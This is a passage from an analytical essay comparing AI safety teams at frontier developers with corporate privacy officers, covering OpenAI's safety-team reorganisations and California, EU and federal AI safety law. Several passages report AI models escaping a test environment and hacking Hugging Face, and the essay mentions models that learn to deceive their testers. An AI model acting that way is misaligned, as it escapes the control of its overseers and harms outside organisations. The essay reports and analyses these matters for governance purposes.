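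Privacy officers also faced competitive pressure, particularly in advertising, where a company that collects more data can often charge more. Twitter had a commercial reason to target advertising with the phone numbers that users supplied for security. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. A privacy officer who proposed that kind of restraint voluntarily would have met strong resistance. But privacy officers could point out that the law applied to competitors too, and that a fine might cost more than the data was worth.

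The Apple case also shows that caution can be profitable, since Apple has long used privacy to sell iPhones. To a degree, AI developers can do the same with reliability. Businesses will prefer a model that does not delete their files or leak their secrets, so work on reliability may attract customers. But protection against a catastrophe mostly benefits people who are not customers, and buyers get the same protection whether or not they pay for it. The safeguards can also annoy paying customers, as Anthropic found when its weapons filters blocked harmless requests.

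Privacy officers also faced competitive pressure, but it rarely made their caution useless. A safety officer who blocks a launch may lose the company money and still fail to prevent the harm, and the chief executive can point this out.

### Asking for a joint slowdown

In July 2026 employees of several frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), did not yet call for a slowdown. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It also said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

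*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signers on 28 July, which later rose to 1,171. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, then safety researchers at OpenAI, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signers, about a third, worked at OpenAI. They also say Wang coined the term "pacing".

The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as did Jared Kaplan. If Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, both people who approve the company's risk reports have said publicly that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down by itself.

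Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports his argument that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He also told CBS News that the "exponential" pace of AI was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

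The petition is better evidence than one executive's essay, because so many people at competing companies signed it, including people who do the research that they may want to slow. Calls for a joint slowdown still invite cynicism, since a company gives up nothing by asking for one until somebody organises it, and a freeze would suit whoever was ahead.

Karnofsky had doubted in February that companies could arrange a slowdown among themselves. The usual model here is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both be better off cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. He thinks it does not fit, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, signatures from the leading companies are not enough, and somebody has to bind the followers too. This may be why the signers addressed the government and asked for an international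 effort. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the petition that he would also like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei's essay, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. This is consistent with its policy and with his request that everyone slow down. But a safety officer who quotes the essay to support delaying a single launch can expect the reply that Amodei meant the whole industry.

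## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026: research staff or compliance staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches, but most AI safety staff never do. They run experiments, train models and write software. OpenAI has created, merged and dissolved several such teams since 2023, and their history suggests that research staff need things from a company that privacy officers did not.

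### The promise to Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on the problem, spread over four years. Compute is processing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run models.

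OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it at a very large scale. To check its methods, the team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the compute shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

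OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other teams.

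Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing the models then in development more than theories about controlling future ones. That is a reasonable research strategy, since theories about systems that don't exist are hard to check, but it also moved safety staff towards work that the next launch needed anyway.

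OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions at the time, but it later told US senators in a letter that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. It also promised in the letter to keep the pledge, according to NDTV. The 2023 announcement gives some support to OpenAI's claim about the pledge's scope, because the company wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI made the pledge while launching one team, whose members evidently expected much of the compute.

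The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 5% a year for four years or very little until the final year. In 2024 Altman reaffirmed it as at least 20% of the company's computing resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The original promise was a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while Altman's wording seems to cover a fifth of everything it has. If, to use invented numbers, the company's capacity tripled every year and it permanently reserved a fifth of its 2023 capacity for safety, safety's share would drop from 20% to under 7% after one year and to about 0.7% after three.

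Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had presumably lost the argument they were describing. They had reason to stay anonymous because, under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. (Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was removing it.) The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. One said it had been bad from the start.

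The sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough standing in the company to get the team compute. The researchers who remained after he left did not inherit his influence. Like Sutskever's, Jared Kaplan's position at Anthropic owes a lot to his being a founder.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person in every area. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter's figure includes people who build filters, write rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse, so the two figures don't show that safety research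 recovered.

### What a research team needs

A privacy office needs legal authority and access to product plans. With those, a lawyer can compare a proposal with the law and object to it. Managers can make this difficult by hiding the plans, but in the European Union an employer that doesn't keep its data protection officer informed is breaking the law.

Like a chief privacy officer, a safety research team needs authority and access, but it also needs computing power, models to study and permission to publish. The executives it might have to oppose control all of these, as well as the researchers' jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

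Compute is the easiest of these to withhold, because an executive can give the chips to a team with a product due next month without rejecting any safety argument. A privacy officer may also have to fight over budgets, but an impact assessment takes a few people's time, while a large safety experiment may need the same chips as the company's next model.

Safety researchers need internal access because the riskiest models are often unreleased. To find out when a model learned to deceive its testers, they may need copies from several stages of its training, including versions without the usual safeguards. Researchers who resign lose that access. A privacy lawyer can leave a bank and do similar work at a hospital, but a safety researcher who leaves a frontier developer has to join a rival or study whatever models outsiders can get.

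Publication lets other scientists check the work, and gives researchers a reputation that does not depend on their manager. A company has good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a new way to defeat its safeguards, but it can also use those reasons to withhold embarrassing results. Miles Brundage, whose AGI Readiness team OpenAI disbanded in October 2024, named limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving.

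Research staff have an advantage over most privacy officers because rivals want to hire them. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. The threat of losing such people to a competitor should make executives more careful, but each departure leaves the company with fewer people willing to object.

Ending a research programme also leaves no obligation unmet. OpenAI missed no deadline or required filing when it dissolved Superalignment, whereas a company that fired its whole privacy office would still have to answer customers who asked for their data.

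*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) had already reported similar troubles, based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations cut the workers off from colleagues they relied on and knowledge they needed. Individuals therefore had to raise problems themselves, at personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

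*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also drew on interviews with people in industry, and found that companies tended to act on responsible AI only in reaction to outside pressure. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied depended on outside pressure too, but a regulator supplied it steadily.

Both studies are dated, although the finding about reorganisations has held up. Their interviewees mostly dealt with problems such as biased algorithms, not models that might escape control, and today's safety teams have more money and prestige. Like Bamberger and Mulligan's, these studies were qualitative, so they can't show how common each problem was. But their interviewees did the work day to day, while Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers admired by their peers, which probably explains part of the difference in mood.

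### The July 2026 reorganisation

Early in 2026, OpenAI closed a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and moved its members to other teams (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, then announced his departure in July.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in the same week of July that he was also leaving. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new structure. Mia Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, would be interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

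Chen's reason for the change was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the reorganization was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

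News of the merger broke on 10 July, ten days before OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, so the merger was not a response to the attack. The merger also cannot explain why staff had misread the warnings in May and June.

The departures are also weaker evidence of hostility to safety than they appear. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also left within about a month, as OpenAI prepared to go public. The deputy, Fidji Simo, stepped down after medical leave. One of Axios' sources described the departures as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The turnover could still weaken OpenAI's safety work, because new managers have to learn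 what their predecessors knew.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior people in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, but Constantin thinks no single team "now holds the whole picture". Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that one of the newspaper's sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

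"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story after hearing from OpenAI and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Brockman said the wider restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". By OpenAI's account, then, the specialists were still doing the same work under one person.

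The two accounts overlap a good deal but differ on whether specialists who no longer have their own head are still a team. Constantin notes that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputes the division of work by subject. OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams in April 2025, after an earlier head of preparedness stepped down. It hired a new head in early 2026, but by August that person no longer held the post.

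For safety, it matters more whether someone is responsible for combining the specialists' findings. Suppose a model falls just short of OpenAI's thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement. Each specialist could correctly report that the model was below the threshold, but a model that can nearly do both may be more dangerous than either result suggests. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain is responsible for noticing this. Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and a head of preparedness would have had more time for this work.

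The public had to decide whether to believe anonymous sources or OpenAI's press office about Preparedness. A dispute like this could hardly arise over a European data protection officer, because the GDPR requires a company to publish the officer's contact details and give them to the regulator. An outsider can send an email to find out whether the post is filled.

### Building the safeguards and judging them

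Many safety staff do work that also improves the product. Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method began largely as safety research and helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Executives therefore have a reason to value alignment researchers that is unrelated to fear of a regulator, whereas few privacy officers have helped create their company's main source of revenue.

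The same people may invent safeguards for the product and then help judge whether it is safe enough to release. Heidecke's job covered all of this. Stan lists model alignment, a training method that rewards models for following written rules, and the tests for dangerous capabilities. The double role therefore existed before the July merger, which extended it to a more senior post.

When the same staff train and test a model, they can distort the evidence even if everybody is honest. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. Staff train it to refuse those 50 and others like them, run the test again and find no failures. On 1,000 new requests, the model might still fail 30 times. The repeated test mostly measures how well the staff fixed the problems they knew about. They can avoid this by keeping some requests from whoever trains the model, but that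 requires separate trainers and testers, which a company in a hurry may see as duplication.

A researcher who has spent a year on a safeguard will find it hard to conclude that it doesn't work, particularly in the week of a launch. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, had a job closer to a privacy officer's, but such reports still rely on tests that researchers design and run.

### Should safety sit inside research?

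Chen makes a good case for the merger. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can add filters or ask for a delay, but cannot change how the company trained it. If the model has learned to mislead its testers, the team probably needed to find out months earlier. Staff who work alongside the model's developers can see early results, understand them and argue for different training data.

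The Hugging Face attack also supports this argument. A release review would not have caught a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and somebody might have acted on the June alerts if the on-call responders had been in closer contact with the alignment specialists.

Appointing Glaese, who led alignment before the merger, may also have strengthened safety by giving a safety specialist authority over research. Whether it did depends largely on which research teams Glaese controls and what OpenAI rewards Glaese for. A vice president judged mainly on how quickly good models appear will find it hard to argue for a delay, whatever their background.

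The case against giving research and safety the same boss is that OpenAI loses a separate judgement. If they have different bosses, a serious disagreement has to go to somebody above them both, which leaves a trail of messages and meetings. A shared boss can settle it alone, so fewer people would know about the disagreement, even if the decision might be the same. The EU court's reasoning in *X-FAB Dresden* supports this argument.

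Privacy has its own version of this problem. Privacy engineers build tools that delete old records, disguise people's identities in a dataset or limit who can open a file, and companies often place them in product teams. Google's Street View project shows why. Between 2007 and 2010 its cars collected private data from unprotected home Wi-Fi networks. The US Federal Communications Commission later found that the engineer who wrote the code had a privacy discussion with a company lawyer on his to-do list, but the discussion never took place. A privacy engineer on the Street View team might have spotted the problem without waiting for a meeting. In October 2010 Google put Alma Whitten, an engineer, in charge of privacy across its engineering and product teams.

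Embedding privacy engineers works fairly well because someone else decides what they have to achieve. The law may require a company to delete a customer's records, an engineer writes the tool to do it, and an auditor can check whether the records are gone. Safety researchers inside a model-development team may have to decide what "safe" means, invent a way to measure it, and report whether their own model passes.

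People outside these teams do review OpenAI's decisions. A staff advisory group weighs the evidence on each major model, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop a release. But both depend heavily on tests that the merged teams run, so they are better at catching a bad decision than at noticing that evidence is missing.

OpenAI shelved its new Astra model less than three months after Glaese took charge, which shows that safety staff in the merged structure can still stop a model. But this is only one case, and a clear test failure is the easiest kind of problem to act on. It would be harder to act on a researcher's unease about a model that had passed its tests, and outsiders would probably not hear about it unless the researcher quit.

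## California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act: is there a regulator to fear?

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the EU AI Act, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Chief privacy officers gained much of their influence because executives feared the FTC. Safety teams could gain influence the same way if executives come to fear one of these new enforcers.

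### Whom the laws cover and what they require

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. As Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and works with outside experts. It must also send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of the risks from using its models internally.

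SB 53 lets the company decide what to promise. It lists the topics a framework must cover, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not require anyone to withhold a model from release. California did something similar for privacy in 2003, when it required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. Many companies responded with long policies that promised very little.

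Earlier drafts of SB 53 were tougher. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' assessments of internal risks from the public. According to another analysis, from the California Legislature, lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The FTC could also shape privacy practice in less formal ways, but California's attorney general mostly has to bring a case.

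The AI Act's safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Developers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. Signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, and the code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release.

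These duties began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before the power to fine under the EU AI Act took effect. The Act might not have covered most of the attack anyway, because an internal research model did most of the hacking, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. SB 53 covers a model from the start of training, so it doesn't have this gap.

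New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a more detailed framework and follow it |
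| Enforcer | California's attorney general | European Commission | New York's attorney general |
| Start | January 2026 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026.

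### Which fine could change a launch?

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. Its revenue has grown since, but the AI Act bases its maximum fine on the previous financial year, so the 2025 figure applies to a fine in 2026. OpenAI earned about $1.5 million an hour that year, or SB 53's maximum penalty every 40 minutes. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $390 million, or 11 days' revenue. A $5 billion penalty, like Facebook's in 2019, would take OpenAI more than four months to earn. But Facebook was a bigger company, and its penalty was about 9% of its annual revenue. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would be roughly $1.2 billion.

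Whether a fine changes a decision also depends on how much it costs to obey the law and how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose delaying a launch by a month would cost OpenAI a hypothetical 5% of that month's revenue, or about $54 million. Executives who cared only about money would delay if the fine multiplied by its probability exceeded $54 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Probability at which a $54 million delay is cheaper |
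|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | None; even a certain fine is too small |
| AI Act maximum | $390 million | 3% | Above 14% |
| Same share of revenue as Facebook paid | $1.2 billion | 9% | Above 5% |
| Same amount as Facebook paid | $5 billion | 38% | Above 1% |

California could allege several violations, but it would have to prove 55 and win the maximum penalty for each before the delay cost less than the penalties. SB 53's penalty section also leaves open whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation.

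The AI Act's maximum fine is large enough to matter, but Twitter's history suggests it might not be enough. The $150 million Twitter paid the FTC in 2022 was also about 3% of its previous year's revenue. Less than six months later, under a new owner, Twitter launched its paid verification badge without a proper privacy review.

An order to withdraw a model could be more frightening. If Europe provided a fifth of OpenAI's revenue (another invented figure), a ban on its main models there would put more than $200 million a month at risk. The Commission would be reluctant to take a product away from millions of Europeans, but a safety officer could reasonably warn the chief executive that it might.

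A company preparing to sell shares to the public does not want a court to find that it broke an AI safety law, even if the fine is trivial. SB 53's effect on a launch probably depends much more on the embarrassment of such a finding than on the $1 million fine.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release broke SB 53. It argued that at this level the framework required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

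OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to act on its own for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that autonomy. It was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it does not appear to have taken any public action over the model. Not For Private Gain still cited the complaint in September as a reason to question OpenAI's compliance.

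OpenAI wrote the rule and was also the first to interpret it. Before 2026, its interpretation would have been final. Under SB 53, a court could disagree. That should help staff who favour the stricter reading, because they can warn that the attorney general may agree with them. But if a complaint brings no visible response for ten months, executives may discount the warning.

The dispute also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove ambiguous promises from the next version.

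### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and identifies several promises that are missing or weaker.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
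| A model reaches a "critical" capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, capability thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

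If the critics have read the two documents correctly, OpenAI could sideline its Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that weighs the evidence on major models, without violating the framework that SB 53 enforces. The gap for internal models is also striking, given what one of those models did at Hugging Face two months later.

The critics' comparison suggests that OpenAI promised less once its promises became enforceable. The timing fits, since OpenAI wrote the longer list of promises before SB 53 existed, faced a complaint under the new law in February, and published the shorter list in May.

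But OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework and still acted on it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work over the summer as its Astra model approached the critical level for cyber operations. Anthropic had also separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones by publishing a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The compliance framework did not include Anthropic's promise to pause, so fear of SB 53 is a poor explanation for why Anthropic dropped that promise two months later.

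The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that OpenAI kept its more ambitious promises but made itself legally answerable for fewer of them. A careful lawyer at any company would advise the same, and the laws made it easy by letting developers choose what to put in their frameworks.

A fine too small to delay a launch could still lead a company to shorten a document, because the company loses almost nothing by removing a sentence and even a small legal risk is reason enough to do it. Different people also make the two decisions, since lawyers draft the compliance document and executives decide on launches.

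The FTC had the same problem with privacy. Some of its first cases, such as the one against the web-hosting company GeoCities in 1998, accused companies of breaking promises in their own privacy policies, so a company could protect itself by promising less. The agency responded by looking beyond the promises. SB 53 goes a little way in this direction by also forbidding false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept advertising a voluntary framework while ignoring it could therefore still violate the law.

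OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it would review the document at least once a year and add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. By September 2026, it had not updated the framework for 17 months, and Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capability before OpenAI had added the safeguards. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. A safety team that wanted to hold the company to its own rules would have found none written for its most dangerous model.

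### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

The suit appears to rest mainly on laws other than SB 53. On its title page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the public's safety or comfort. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A breach of another statute can count as unlawful, so SB 53 may still come into the case.

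The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

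The state has yet to prove these allegations. Pusateri has a point about rivals, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also got into other organisations' systems. Bonta had said in September that his staff were "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The range of possible penalties is much wider under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53, even though the maximum is only $2,500 per violation, because courts can count violations in different ways. If each loss of control counted as one violation, eighty of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants. The courts had counted roughly 240,000 communications at $1,250 each. If a court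 found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safeguards and counted each person as a violation, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge would probably award far less, and the state would first have to show that the statements were misleading and how many people they reached.

California also wants a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests its models. Such an order could interrupt training for weeks, so it might worry executives more than the penalty.

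### Vague duties and who interprets them

Bonta's choice of laws makes the comparison with privacy closer. "Unfair" is the kind of vague word that gave American privacy officers their influence. SB 53's reporting deadlines and publication rules are much more precise, so a lawyer can turn them into a checklist. Once the company has completed it, executives have little reason to consult the safety team, as happened with privacy officers in Spain.

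The AI Act sets precise deadlines, but each company must judge whether it has assessed and reduced a serious risk well enough. Only people who understand the models can make that judgment, so the Act may raise a safety team's standing more than SB 53 does, provided the Commission scrutinizes those judgments.

Vague law doesn't automatically help safety researchers. The leading privacy officers knew the regulators well, so they were the obvious people to predict what the FTC would do. At a frontier developer, executives worried about a nuisance suit may turn to litigators and lobbyists instead. A safety team would benefit only if someone on it could connect the technical evidence with what an attorney general was likely to find unreasonable. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports, had roughly that job until he resigned.

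The suit could also make staff more cautious about what they write down. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and withheld details of the full range of incidents. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over more, a memo in which a researcher objected to restarting the tests in July could become evidence. Managers who expect this should take such memos seriously, but they may also tell researchers to raise concerns by phone. Facebook's consent order avoids some of this problem by requiring the company to record which safeguards it rejected and why.

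Other enforcers are using general laws too. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of attorneys general who have pressed OpenAI for answers about the attack. Florida sued the company in June over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users. That case is not about frontier risks, but the Florida Attorney General's Office is asking the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A chief executive who might have to pay would probably listen more carefully than one whose lawyer could say that the liability is the company's, as Elon Musk's lawyer did.

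Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports from the end of September that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. But since June the president has been able to dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, so executives may think the outcome depends on the White House.

### The federal position

The main federal proposal is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

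The bill would do several things that SB 53 does not. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. Its staff would report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, a vague standard that would need a lot of interpretation. The developer would have to respond to each recommendation within 14 days.

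The annual auditor would also have to assess how the company had appointed and empowered the senior staff responsible for its framework. If a safety officer had an impressive title but no authority, the auditor could report that, and the company would have to publish the report with redactions.

Most penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a new violation. A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million, nearly as much as the AI Act's maximum for OpenAI. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which would worry a developer more than any fine in the table above. The risk would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

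The bill's weak point is who would enforce it. The secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss, would choose the under secretary who runs the system. State attorneys general could also sue, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. An administration sympathetic to the developer could sue first and settle on easy terms, which would probably leave the states with nothing to pursue. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53 and RAISE. California would lose much of its own law and get a stronger federal one that the federal government might not enforce, though general laws like the one Bonta is using would survive.

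Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill when Bonta sued in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one, according to Barmann. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. Duball reports that by October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework Trump had laid out.

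Trump made mixed statements about AI regulation in November. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A safety officer can quote the first statement and an executive who wants to wait and see can quote the second, but the statements give neither of them a basis for planning.

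### When a pending law helps

Even before it takes effect, a law can strengthen people inside a company. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. During those two years, privacy officers asking for staff and money could point to a fixed enforcement date, a known text and a maximum fine of 4% of turnover.

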